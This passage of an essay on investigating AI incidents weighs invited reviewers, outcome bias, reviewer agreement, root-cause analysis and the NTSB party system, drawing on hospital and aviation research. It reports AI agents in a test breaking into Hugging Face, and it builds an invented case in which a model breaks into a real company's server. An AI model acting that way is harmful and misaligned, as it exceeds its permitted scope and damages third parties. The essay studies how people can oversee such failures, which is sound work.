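In real cases, experts also choose their clients. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists for *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased Before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* and found that the more strongly they opposed the death penalty, the more willing they were to work for the defence in capital cases. Something similar could happen in AI if researchers who think a company is reckless are less willing to accept its terms. Those who accept could then be more sympathetic to the company before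 anyone tries to influence them.

The comparison with forensic experts is imperfect because an AI reviewer isn't part of an adversarial court case. But METR's staff, who worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, had far more contact with the company than the experts in this experiment had with their supposed client, whom they met for 15 minutes.

### Reviewers whom the authors suggest

Scientific publishing offers a closer comparison with invited review. Journal editors ask other scientists to review a paper before it is published, and many journals let authors suggest reviewers. *Differences in Review Quality and Recommendations for Publication Between Peer Reviewers* (Schroter, Tite and colleagues, 2006) compared reviewers suggested by authors with those chosen by editors on 329 papers at ten medical journals. *Are reviewers suggested by authors as good as those chosen by editors?* (Wager,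 Parkin and Tamber, 2006) did the same for 100 papers. In both studies, raters scored the quality of each review without knowing who had suggested the reviewer.

| | Quality score out of 5 | Recommended acceptance | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schroter and colleagues: authors' suggestions | 2.58 | 57% | 13% |
| Schroter and colleagues: editors' choices | 2.64 | 46% | 24% |
| Wager and colleagues: authors' suggestions | 2.24 | 47% | 10% |
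| Wager and colleagues: editors' choices | 2.34 | 35% | 23% |

Reviewers suggested by authors were about as good as those chosen by editors at tasks such as discussing a paper's methods and backing up their comments, but their recommendations were more favorable. Kowalczuk, Dudbridge and colleagues (2015), in *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports*, found the same pattern in 800 reviews from three journals. At two of the journals, only 2% to 5% of author-suggested reviewers recommended rejection.

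Favouritism may not be the reason that reviewers suggested by authors are kinder. Schroter and colleagues think authors may suggest experts who appreciate why the work matters, while reviewers chosen by editors may care less about the topic. In the papers that Wager and colleagues studied, the gap between the two groups also closed after the authors had answered the criticisms, with 65% of one group and 66% of the other recommending acceptance.

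Kinder recommendations can still affect whether a paper is accepted. Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, examined 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to PLOS ONE. The journal accepted 89% of the papers whose reviewers had all been suggested by the authors, 67% of those whose reviewers had all been found by the editor, and 79% of those with both. Nobody assigned reviewers at random, so the three groups of papers may have differed in other ways. Editors rated the reviews from author-suggested reviewers slightly lower, but they knew who had suggested each reviewer. Editors seem to have been less swayed at the journals Schroter and colleagues studied. When author-suggested and editor-chosen reviewers disagreed there, the final decision matched each one's recommendation about half the time.

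If invited reviewers of AI companies behave like this, their detailed findings deserve more trust than their overall verdicts. But a developer's redactions can leave readers with the verdict and little of the detail, as Anthropic's did in November. METR's conclusions in that case were unflattering, though a reader who suspected they were too lenient would have had little to check them against.

### Knowing how it ended

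Even an unpaid reviewer can be unfair. People tend to rate the same decision lower after a bad result, which is called outcome bias. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* repeats a well-known 1988 experiment using the hypothetical case of a man with severe chest pain. He has an operation that would relieve the pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. His decision is equally wise whether he lives or dies, because he knew the same things when he made it.

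Experts, too, judge the same decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. In 1991 Caplan and colleagues found that anaesthetists rated identical care lower when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports a June 2023 experiment in which 62 Dutch doctors who supervise trainees in general practice each judged six trainees' diagnostic decisions. Each case had two versions, identical except for a final sentence that said whether the patient did well or badly. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average score was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. A score of 5 or below meant that the trainee's performance was insufficient, so a one-point difference could decide whether a trainee passed.

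The bias may be weaker when the care was clearly good. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit* tested 191 clinicians, most of them emergency physicians, on four cases. They rated the care lower after a bad outcome in three cases, but not in the one the researchers had designed to show excellent care.

The most important decisions in an AI incident are rarely so clear. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test could continue. That advice looks dreadful now that agents in a later test have broken into Hugging Face. If those agents had run out of time and stopped, a reviewer might well have called the same advice reasonable, or never looked at it.

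Investigators can therefore be too harsh on people whose decisions ended in disaster and too lenient on those who were lucky. The leniency may be more dangerous for AI, because so many incidents have done little damage so far.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers also disagree with one another, even when they have no stake in the answer. In 2001 Hayward and Hofer asked physicians whether particular hospital deaths had been preventable and found little agreement. Later research has mostly confirmed this.

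Researchers measure agreement between reviewers with reliability, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between cases. It ranges from 0, where ratings carry no information about the case, to 1, where reviewers agree perfectly. *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* reports a reliability of 0.27 in British data and about 0.23 in American data for a single rating of preventability, and notes that almost all earlier studies got similar results. So about three-quarters of the variation came from which reviewer rated the death and from other noise.

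A hospital that relies on one reviewer can easily overestimate or underestimate how preventable a death was. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, four physicians separately rated each of 480 deaths for preventability on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 5.7, and the reliability of one reviewer was only 0.14. If one physician rates a death at 80, the best estimate of a large group's average rating under a simple statistical model is about 16, which is 5.7 plus 0.14 times the difference between 80 and 5.7.

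The researchers also used the ratings to sort the deaths into two groups, and classed 8.4% of the deaths as "possibly preventable". A single physician reviewing a death in that group had only about a 25% chance of rating it above 50, and a 50% chance of rating it at 25 or below. So one reviewer would miss most of the deaths that deserved further review.

Adding reviewers improves reliability, but slowly. If one reviewer has reliability *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). When *r* is 0.25, four reviewers reach 0.57, and it takes twelve to reach 0.8. The hospital researchers report 0.68 for their four reviewers, well above the 0.39 that the formula gives for a single-reviewer reliability of 0.14, so the size of the gain there is uncertain.

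The formula also assumes that the reviewers make different mistakes. People with the same training and friends may share mistakes, and copies of one AI model very likely will. If METR had used twelve copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether an agent meant to deceive anyone, all twelve could have wrongly cleared the agent for the same reason.

Bringing in outsiders doesn't solve this problem. In *Trauma-related preventable death*, five outside specialists judged 36 deaths at a hospital in Amsterdam. They agreed poorly on which were preventable, scoring 0.298 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

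Reviewers agree more on questions of fact. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good agreement on whether medical care had harmed a patient, but only fair agreement on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. The three accounts of the Hugging Face attack also agreed more on what the agents had done than on why.

Precise questions may help with causes as well. *Proposal of a Standardized Questionnaire to Structure Clinical Peer Reviews of Mortality* describes a form for reviewing deaths after pancreatic surgery. When reviewers used it to reassess 20 deaths, their answers on whether care could have been improved agreed well with the original review, at 0.765 on a similar scale. Twenty deaths are too few to be sure, and a form can make reviewers' answers consistent without making them correct.

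### Insiders and outsiders on the same cases

The most direct test would compare what insiders and outsiders find when they investigate the same failures. Hospitals have been holding reviews for a long time, but few such comparisons exist, and those are weak.

*Towards optimising local reviews of severe incidents in maternity care* (Shah, Kemp and colleagues, 2016) is the most useful study. It covered 33 cases of severe complications, mostly heavy bleeding, from six English maternity units. The units should have reviewed all of their own cases, but five were never reviewed, either because somebody had decided there was nothing to learn or because staff had no time. The researchers then gave the anonymised records to specialists from other regions, and two obstetricians, a midwife and two anaesthetists examined each woman's care.

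The outside reviewers found that better care might have changed the outcome for 11 of the women. The units' own reviewers had identified those improvements in only four of those cases. The outside reviewers also suggested a different clinical approach in 16 cases, which the units' own reviewers never did.

One woman's womb turned inside out after she gave birth. Her unit wrote no formal report, and concluded that staff had acted appropriately and that "no reason could be found for it". The outside reviewers thought staff had almost certainly mismanaged the last stage of labour. They also noticed that nobody had properly planned her pain relief, which had delayed the birth.

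But the insiders mentioned local conditions in seven cases, such as staff dealing with two emergencies at once or a room too small for resuscitation. The outsiders, who had only the medical records, mentioned none. The insiders were not obviously protecting their colleagues. They recommended action over an individual's performance in four cases and the outsiders in none, though the difference could be due to chance. The outsiders found something to praise in every case, and the insiders did so in 18.

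The outsiders' advantage may have had little to do with independence. They had training, a standard method and five people from three professions, whereas only one of the local reviews included all three professions. Shah and colleagues say they can't tell whether the outside view or the mix of professions made the difference. They also couldn't establish which was right when the outside and local reviews disagreed. The outside reviews cost about £2,100 per case, which the researchers thought too expensive for routine use, but that would be a small expense for a developer investigating a serious incident.

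*A Retrospective, Longitudinal External Study of the robustness and reproducibility* describes outside assessors who rechecked a hospital's audit of its own antibiotic prescribing. Of 128 prescriptions meant to prevent infection after surgery, the hospital had judged 80 inappropriate, while the outsiders judged 111 inappropriate. The hospital's auditors were clearly not hiding everything, since they found fault with more than 60% of the hospital's own prescriptions, but they were still more lenient than the outsiders.

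Other research on outside review often doesn't measure what the reviewers found. In *Two decades of external peer review of cancer care in general hospitals*, Kilsdonk, Siesling and colleagues (2015) interviewed staff at 15 Dutch hospitals about three rounds of outside review over 16 years. The staff thought the reviews had improved several things, but the interviews can't show whether outsiders found problems the hospitals would have missed.

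These comparisons, together with the nurse's count of missing complications at Massachusetts General, are reasonable evidence that outsiders find faults that insiders overlook, but weaker evidence that outsiders explain failures better. The maternity cases suggest giving outsiders the records and also letting them question staff, who can tell them about circumstances such as the second emergency down the corridor.

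### Safeguards when there are few reviewers

Unlike pollution auditing in Gujarat, AI has a shortage of qualified reviewers. If only a few dozen people can competently review a frontier model, and some of them have worked for the developer or hope to, some of the safeguards above would still be practical, but others would take up every qualified reviewer.

A third party could choose the reviewers even from a short list. Gujarat had only 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Any of those firms could sample a chimney, but AI incidents call for different specialties, and an expert in training data may be little use on a network break-in. Strictly random assignment would therefore waste scarce expertise. An agency could instead pick suitable reviewers and still get most of the benefit of random assignment, as long as the developer had no say. Duflo and colleagues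 suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. This would suit AI, provided the assignments end before reviewers grow too close to the company.

The developer would also have to accept the investigator chosen for it. Gujarat's regulator could order a plant to use its assigned auditor, and a similar requirement for AI developers would probably need to be set in law too.

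Pooled payment is simpler because it doesn't require additional reviewers. Developers could pay into a fund according to their size, and the fund could cover salaries and computing power. But METR depends on developers mainly for access, and a fund alone would not give reviewers a right to see the records.

Random re-checks would need some extra people, who could be less specialised. The colleges in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the readings. A second team of competent engineers could classify a random fifth of the transcripts behind a report again, using the same written questions, and publish how often they disagreed with the first team. They should concentrate on facts, since honest reviewers often disagree about causes. That disagreement also makes a bonus for accuracy risky, because it could reward a reviewer for agreeing with the majority.

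Investigators can't use twelve reviewers for every judgment, but they could add reviewers for the two or three that matter most, such as whether a manager ignored a clear warning. Each reviewer should answer in writing before talking to the others, and the report should state how many gave each answer. If three people discuss a draft until they agree, readers can't tell whether all three would have reached that conclusion alone.

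Hiding the outcome from reviewers is inexpensive but difficult, because everyone qualified to judge OpenAI's decision of 27 June has heard about the Hugging Face incident. An agency could remove the names and dates, give reviewers only what the staff knew that day, and mix the case with similar alerts from other tests and other companies. The reviewers would decide in each case whether to stop the test. Developers would have to hand over records of alerts that didn't lead to incidents, which they have had little reason to show anyone.

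## Is the method at fault? Criticisms of root-cause analysis

Even an independent reviewer can miss important causes if the method makes it easy to stop early. Hospitals usually investigate serious events with root-cause analysis, a structured inquiry that works back from the event to its underlying causes and recommends remedies. METR and several US agencies now want investigators to find the root causes of AI incidents, so the method's record in hospitals is relevant. Many people who have studied its use there are disappointed.

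### How hospitals do it

Psychologists and engineers developed root-cause analysis, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power used it long before hospitals did. Wald and Shojania explain in *Root Cause Analysis* that the method is appealing because a nuclear company can't wait for several reactor accidents to compare statistically, so it has to learn what it can from one. Hospitals have the same problem with rare mistakes, such as operating on the wrong part of the body. The method reached American medicine in the mid-1990s through the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The commission has required it after serious events since 1997.

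Hospitals don't all do root-cause analysis the same way. *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis* describes it as "a toolbox rather than a single method". One of the fullest descriptions is the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), whose title stands for "root cause analysis and action".

Under this guidance, one person scores the event within 72 hours for how bad it was and how likely it is to happen again. They score a near miss by the worst outcome that could plausibly have happened. In a made-up example, an MRI scanner's magnet pulls in a patient's oxygen cylinder. Nobody gets hurt, but the event receives the highest score because the cylinder could have killed someone.

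The hospital's leaders then appoint a team of four to six people, including an expert in the kind of work involved, someone unfamiliar with it, and a leader trained in the method. The team draws up a timeline, visits the scene, interviews the people involved and compares what happened with what should have happened. It then asks why each difference occurred. Some teams use the "five whys", in which each answer leads to another "why". Others draw a diagram with a branch for each kind of cause, such as equipment, staffing or management. Wald and Shojania think that for an analysis to be credible, the team must consider every branch before rejecting any.

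Finally, the team recommends remedies. Each one gets a deadline, a way to measure whether it worked, and a single person responsible for it. The chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each remedy and should explain any rejection. The whole analysis should take no more than 30 to 45 days.

### Does it prevent the next accident?

*Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine* (Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost, 2008) describes a nurse who accidentally connected a patient's epidural painkillers to a vein. The mixture contained a local anaesthetic that could have killed the patient in the bloodstream. The hospital's team found flaws in the design of the catheter but thought fixing them was beyond its scope, so it recommended retraining the staff. American hospitals had reported 1,600 similar mix-ups since 1999, and many of them had presumably led to a root-cause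 analysis too.

Wu and colleagues complained that medicine had adopted root-cause analysis without testing whether it reduced risk. By then the Department of Veterans Affairs alone had completed more than 7,000 analyses, and experts estimated that each took 20 to 90 person-hours.

The most rigorous study that Wald and Shojania found came from a Texas hospital that analysed all its serious, preventable drug errors. Reports of serious harm from drugs fell by 45%, from 7.2 to 4.0 per 100,000 patient-days. But the hospital started the programme after a widely publicised death, which might have made everyone more careful anyway. The study also had no comparison group and relied on staff to report the errors.

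Later research hasn't settled the question. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of hospitals' own investigations, found no study with comprehensive data on whether incidents happened again. In one study it covers, local managers rated the effects of 277 remedies their hospitals had carried out, judging 84% "better" or "much better" and none "worse". This is weak evidence, because the managers were grading their own hospitals' changes.

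A single hospital would struggle to measure the effect of root-cause analysis. Suppose, using invented figures, that its surgeons leave a sponge inside a patient twice a year on average. If the hospital changed nothing, it would still by chance have one such case or none in about 41% of years. A good or bad year after an investigation therefore proves very little. Critics are right that hospitals haven't shown that root-cause analysis works, but the critics haven't shown that it fails. An AI developer with four known intrusions would have the same difficulty proving that its fixes had worked.

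### Convenient causes

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) lists eight problems with the method. The first is its name, which implies that an event has a single root cause, or only a few. Investigators often produce a simple, linear story. Timelines and the five whys encourage this, because a team that follows one answer to the next question tends to forget the other possible answers.

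The National Patient Safety Foundation agrees that the name "root-cause analysis" is misleading and kept it mainly because hospitals were used to it. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on community mental health services, reports that investigators rarely find a root cause for a suicide. Anthropic's researchers also did not find a root cause for their models' biased reasoning.

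But investigators who use the method don't have to stop at one cause. Wald and Shojania describe a blood transfusion reporting system in which staff identified 1,238 root causes for 503 events, or about two and a half per event. Stopping at one cause is a common fault, but a team can avoid it by continuing to look after it finds the first.

The political problem is harder to fix. Peerally and colleagues argue that hospital investigators work to a strict deadline, for their own organisation, and alongside colleagues they will have to face afterwards. Finishing the report can become the goal. The team may stop at a cause that suits everyone, especially if the hospital could not fix a deeper one. The report may also leave out things people said during the inquiry.

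Peerally and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) provides some indirect evidence. It covers 302 analyses from one large teaching hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the team proposed no remedy, and the hospital labelled the case "standard of care met, no action needed". Some of these patients were probably just unlucky. But a member of the hospital's quality staff led each team, and senior doctors and nurses from the departments involved normally sat on it, so the people who decided that no action was needed were often the ones who would have had to act.

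In another case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The team concluded that the hospital's policy for counting sponges was "effective as written despite this occurrence", blamed human error and recommended reminding staff of the policy.

### Weak remedies

Safety engineers would call that reminder a weak remedy. They rank remedies by how much each depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The Department of Veterans Affairs adapted their ranking for hospitals in 2001, and researchers have since used it to grade recommendations. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded all 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses done in the public hospitals of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015.

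| Strength | Examples from RCA2 | Share in Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Tubing that can only be connected the right way; removing unnecessary steps | 8% |
| Medium | Checklists; a quiet room for programming drug pumps; more staff at busy times | 44% |
| Weak | Training; new policies; warning labels | 48% |

In 72% of the analyses, the team made no strong recommendation. At Kellogg's hospital, the most common remedies were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). Kellogg and colleagues report 731 remedies in their summary but 499 in their results, and they don't explain the difference. The lower figure fits their average of 4.7 remedies for each of the 106 analyses that had any.

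Peerally and colleagues describe how weak remedies can fail. A surgeon performing a routine cataract operation put the wrong lens in a patient's eye. There had been two lenses in the operating room, and an assistant had brought in the wrong one. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double-checking and a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens. A year later another surgeon at the same hospital chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

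The ranking is sensible but far from perfect. It grades how well a remedy is likely to work, but Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that no trials had tested the remedies. Some grades are also odd. "Tangible involvement by leadership", which can include managers talking to staff, counts as strong, while a surgical checklist is only medium. But other distinctions are useful. Having a second nurse look over a dose calculation is graded weak, while having two nurses calculate the dose separately is graded medium.

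Hospitals often choose weak remedies because those are the ones they can carry out. A hospital can't redesign a manufacturer's catheter, so it retrains its nurses, and thousands of other hospitals do the same. Wu and colleagues wanted hospitals, professional societies and manufacturers to agree on a new design together. AI developers have less of an excuse because they build the product. They can retrain the model or redesign its test environment, so a developer that responds to a break-in by reminding staff to be careful should explain why.

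Even good recommendations have little effect if hospitals don't carry them out or share them. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45% and 70% of recommended actions. Hospitals often don't report the results to the staff involved, let alone to other hospitals.

### Finding what you look for

Investigators can also miss causes because of what they already believe about accidents. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for accident investigators. Each manual assumed a model of how accidents happen and which factors matter, and all eight models treated causes as acting in a complicated sequence. The researchers argue that investigators find the kinds of causes their model includes, and that those causes then become the list of things to fix.

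The transfusion system is a possible example. Its staff attributed 46% of causes to people, 27% to technology and 27% to organisations. The pattern in the petrochemical industry was very similar, and Wald and Shojania suggest that complex systems may fail in much the same way everywhere. But the categories came from a model for the petrochemical industry. The two fields may have similar accidents, or investigators may have sorted different accidents into the same categories.

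The best test would have several teams with different models investigate the same event. *One event, three investigations* looks at an adverse event in healthcare that three official bodies investigated. It hypothesizes that bodies with different public functions would choose different causes and recommend changes to different things.

Hospital investigators have known about these criticisms for years, but many still focus on what individuals did. *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking* (2025) examined a set of Australian investigations and found that "simple linear thinking persists".

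A developer's choice of investigators partly determines which cause they find, even if all of them are honest. Network engineers will probably look for an open connection, and machine-learning researchers for a problem in the training data. Neither group is likely to examine the managers' decisions.

### Who sits on the team

The National Patient Safety Foundation advises hospitals to interview the people involved in an event but keep them off the team that investigates it. They may feel so guilty that they insist on excessive remedies, or steer the team away from their own part in the event. Their colleagues may find it hard to ask blunt questions in front of them. The foundation would exclude patients and families for the same reasons. It still wants the team to interview them and to consider adding a patient representative who has no connection to the event.

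Of these reasons, the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *RCA2 FAQs and Recommended Resources* (2023) gives more weight to the risk that colleagues would censor what they say to spare someone's feelings. It says people are less likely to steer the team away from themselves. Staff involved in the event can still suggest remedies, but they don't decide what goes into the report.

In *Root cause analysis is not enough*, Spath disagrees, noting that many organisations include the people involved on the team and often get thorough investigations and strong remedies as a result. Etsy's engineers would probably agree with her, since they build the timeline together. Neither side compares teams with and without the people involved, and the institute describes its position as opinion. Its compromise still seems right for AI incidents, because the engineer who set up a test knows things nobody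 else does, and an interviewer can learn them without letting her decide how the report describes her mistake.

The rules do less to restrain senior managers. A manager can't join the team if the event happened in their area or if someone who reports to them is on it. But the institute prefers that the chief executive or another top manager commission the inquiry, and the same people can reject its recommendations. If the team suspects that somebody was deliberately unsafe, it should refer the matter to whoever commissioned the inquiry. This works if a surgeon was drunk, but it works badly if the chief executive commissioned the inquiry and had ordered a test that he knew was dangerous, because the team would have to report his conduct to him.

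England has moved further from the traditional method. In 2022 NHS England, which runs the country's health service, replaced its rules for serious incidents with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Investigators are now supposed to study how the whole system works instead of searching for a root cause, and they can take up to six months instead of 60 days. Hospitals no longer have to investigate every serious incident in the same way. Each hospital plans which incidents to study in depth, though some, such as certain deaths, still require a full investigation. For others, it can use a shorter method, such as a meeting where the staff involved compare what they expected with what happened.

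England's approach to who takes part in a review falls between Etsy's and RCA2's. Under it, the people involved in an incident and their direct managers shouldn't lead the review, but staff, patients and families should take an active part. This gives investigators more of the local knowledge that the outside reviewers of English maternity cases lacked.

Because the framework lets hospitals choose which incidents to study, a hospital can avoid the embarrassing ones. This freedom also makes the framework harder to evaluate. The number of investigations could fall because hospitals have become safer or because they have stopped investigating some incidents, so researchers would need to track harm to patients separately. If AI developers had the same freedom, someone outside the company would need to approve its plan for which incidents to investigate and see the list of those left out.

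According to *Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients*, root-cause analysis is still widely used and recommended internationally, despite doubts about whether it prevents repeat events.

### One AI incident, three explanations

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on a Monday. On the Friday before, managers order one last hacking test and skip the usual two-day check of the test network. A wrong setting has left the network open to the internet. The model can't solve the exercise, treats a real company's server as part of it, and breaks in. Its training had often rewarded getting around obstacles.

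This case is invented, but investigators could reasonably explain a real one like it in any of three ways.

| Explanation | Remedies it permits | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone misconfigured the network | Correct the setting; block any test that can reach the internet | A few days of engineering |
| Training taught the model to get around obstacles | Change the rewards, retrain the model and test it again | Computing power, perhaps months of delay and a less useful model |
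| Managers ran the test under time pressure | Let someone outside the product team postpone tests and releases; stop linking bonuses to release dates | Slower releases, and evidence that a plaintiff could use against the company |

All three explanations are true, because the break-in would not have happened if the network had been closed, if the model had stopped, or if the managers had waited for the check. A developer that publishes only one of them therefore hasn't said anything false.

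The network explanation is clearly the least damaging to the developer, especially if a contractor set up the network. Its remedy, a block that prevents an unsafe test from starting, also ranks as strong on the hospitals' scale because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. A regulator who counted only strong recommendations would rate this report highly, since grading the remedies can't reveal that the investigators stopped too early. The block wouldn't change the model's disposition to break into a company the next time it found a way out, and managers could still skip the next check.

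The explanations also require different evidence. An engineer with the network's records could confirm the wrong setting in an afternoon. To confirm the effect of training, investigators would need the searches, reruns and retraining that METR has proposed. To find out about the time pressure, they would need to read the managers' messages and question the managers. METR's terms at OpenAI excluded both training and the company's safeguards, so reviewers with similar terms could establish little beyond the wrong setting. The developer's staff would already know about the deadline, but they might hesitate to mention it in a report that their managers would read.

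The most expensive explanation isn't necessarily the best one, though. Investigators who distrust the company may be too quick to blame the deadline. They should find out whether the developer also skipped the network check when nobody was in a hurry. If it did, the deadline explains little, and the real problem may be that nobody was responsible for making sure the check happened. Investigators could test the training explanation similarly, by running an earlier version of the model on the same exercise.

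Whoever commissions an investigation can make it harder for investigators to stop at the easiest explanation by including Wald and Shojania's rule about considering every kind of cause in the terms. The investigators would have to report on the network, the training and the managers' decisions, stating for each what evidence they examined, what the developer refused to show them, and why they accepted or rejected it as a cause.

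## Do permanent independent investigators do better?

In other fields, some investigators can question a chief executive without permission and without hoping to be invited back. The US board that investigates plane crashes has long had the power to demand evidence. England's national body for investigating harm to patients got that power in 2023, and a US board that investigated major hacks never had it. All three have had failures that are relevant to designing an AI investigator.

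### Letting the builders help with the facts

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An investigator who blamed a crash on lax regulation was therefore criticising another part of the same department. In 1974 Congress made the board independent because it thought an investigating agency had to be "totally separate and independent from any other" (quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles*). The president now appoints five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)*.

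The board has since criticised the regulator. In its report on the 2025 collision over the Potomac, it blamed the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, as Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* recounts. It also listed the FAA's weak enforcement as a contributing factor in the 2024 blowout of a door plug on an Alaska Airlines jet.

Although the NTSB has subpoena power, it relies heavily on what it calls the party system. It invites the airline, the manufacturer and other organisations involved in a crash to send technical experts, because these organisations often have data and skills that nobody else has.

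Under the NTSB's guidance for these parties, an engineer sent by Boeing, for example, would join a working group led by an NTSB investigator and could not withhold anything relevant. She would need the NTSB's permission to tell colleagues outside the investigation what she has learned. The group records the facts in notes that every member signs, and anyone who disagrees writes an objection next to the disputed passage. She could comment on the draft factual report, but the NTSB's investigator decides what goes into it.

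Boeing has little further part in the investigation. It can submit its own analysis, but NTSB staff work out the causes themselves. Boeing may not comment publicly on the cause until the board adopts its final report.

OpenAI had far more control over METR's review of the Hugging Face attack than a party has over an NTSB investigation. A party can mark records as commercially sensitive but can't veto the report. US law lets the NTSB publish a trade secret to protect public safety, after giving the owner a chance to object.

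The ban on public comment would be harder to justify for AI, because other developers need information about incidents quickly. Under such a rule, Anthropic could not have published its July account of its models' intrusions, and OpenAI could not have described the warnings it had missed. The NTSB lets a company send urgent safety information to its customers, but the investigator in charge has to approve the text first.

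The NTSB also protects candour less completely than hospital conferences do, because people suing for damages can use the facts its investigation uncovers, though not its report. A widow suing an airline could cite the position of the rudder but not the board's opinion on why the pilot moved it. This seems a sensible compromise for AI. The victims of a break-in would get the timeline, and engineers would have somewhat less reason to fear that an investigator's criticism of their judgment would decide a lawsuit.

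### When the parties have something to lose

The party system relies on companies to be honest about evidence that could cost them a lot of money. TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Salon (1999) reported that Boeing, which had built the plane and was a party to the investigation, had withheld a key study from the NTSB. A rule against withholding evidence is hard to enforce when investigators don't know the evidence exists.

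Jim Hall, then the board's chairman, commissioned the research organisation RAND to study the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the party system worked well in most circumstances, but that its conflicts of interest could damage an investigation, or at least people's trust in it. Concern about these conflicts had grown because crashes were costing companies more and the board's findings mattered more in court.

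The rules also favour companies over victims. The manufacturer's engineers help gather the evidence, but victims' representatives can't take part. The NTSB also excludes the company's lawyers and insurers, and the engineers must certify that they aren't there to prepare for litigation, but they will still know what they learned if their employer is sued later.

Flight International reported that RAND found the board "stretched to the limit" and also "insular", because it made too little use of outside expertise. RAND recommended adding experts from government laboratories, universities and independent companies as full members of the investigation. It didn't want to exclude the builders, since the board could not easily replace their knowledge.

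Under its guidance, the NTSB still keeps outside consultants off its working groups except in "extremely rare circumstances". An AI board that copied this rule would invite OpenAI's engineers to investigate an OpenAI incident but exclude METR. Arnold and Llerena's proposal is better on this point because it would let a federal investigator work with outside experts.

Companies have also tried to influence the board's conclusions. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the pilot's use of the rudder broke off the tail fin. The airline's training and Airbus's rudder design had both contributed, so each company stood to benefit if the board emphasised the other's role. Ellen Engelman Conners, who chaired the board, said both companies put its members under intense pressure.

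NTSB staff recommended listing the training ahead of the design. The board reversed the order in a split vote, and two members objected that this played down the training. The Congressional Research Service offers an innocent explanation, that the new order better matched the report's new recommendations, since the board had already issued its recommendations on training. Conners maintained that lobbying had delayed investigations but had never changed the outcome of one.

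Outsiders can't tell whether the lobbying worked. But they know what the staff recommended, how the board changed it and who objected, partly because the law requires the board to hold most such meetings in public. An AI board could easily copy this safeguard by publishing its staff's proposed findings and any changes its members make.

The NTSB can also punish a company without losing access to the evidence. In June 2024, Boeing gave journalists unpublished details about the Alaska Airlines investigation. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation, but Boeing still had to answer the agency's questions. METR would risk losing its access to the evidence if it punished a company.

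Legal powers can't produce records that don't exist, though. Boeing could not give the NTSB any record of who had removed the door plug at its factory, because apparently nobody had made one. A subpoena for a model's transcripts would be just as useless unless developers were required to keep them, as they would be under LawAI's draft for California.

An AI investigator would also need enough staff. The NTSB has fewer than 100 investigators for more than 1,200 aviation events a year, according to the Arnolt Center's *Fly By*. Critics worry that when the board doesn't send its own people to a crash, it depends too much on others for the facts.

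### What English hospitals missed

England created a national investigator after hospitals had repeatedly failed to learn from their own reviews. The Health Foundation's *Reporting and investigations* (2014) said these reviews gave bereaved families false hope that "this won't happen again". It cited the case of James Titcombe, whose son Joshua died in 2008, nine days after he was born at a hospital run by the Morecambe Bay trust.

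In 2015, an independent inquiry into the hospital's maternity unit, led by Bill Kirkup, found 20 significant or major failures of care between 2004 and 2013, associated with the deaths of three mothers and 16 babies. With different care, one of the mothers and 11 of the babies would probably have lived. The trust had treated five serious incidents in 2008 as unconnected, and its own investigations were superficial and too protective of staff.

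The trust had also invited an outsider to review the unit in 2010, but it showed her report to few people and did not give it to the regulators for months. Kirkup's inquiry concluded that the trust had probably suppressed the report, at least in part. The reviewer had done her job, but the trust controlled who could read her report, which is a serious risk with invited reviews.

Donna Ockenden's inquiry into maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford, which published its final report in 2022, examined the care of 1,486 families, mostly between 2000 and 2019. It found that 201 babies could or would have survived with better care. The trust had failed to investigate some serious cases at all and had downgraded others to a local type of review, apparently to avoid outside scrutiny.

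These inquiries don't show how often hospitals' reviews fail, since the government ordered them where it already suspected serious problems. The investigators also knew that the babies had died, which may have made their judgments harsher. But outcome bias can't explain why the Morecambe Bay trust didn't connect five incidents that happened in one year, or why the Shrewsbury trust left some deaths uninvestigated.

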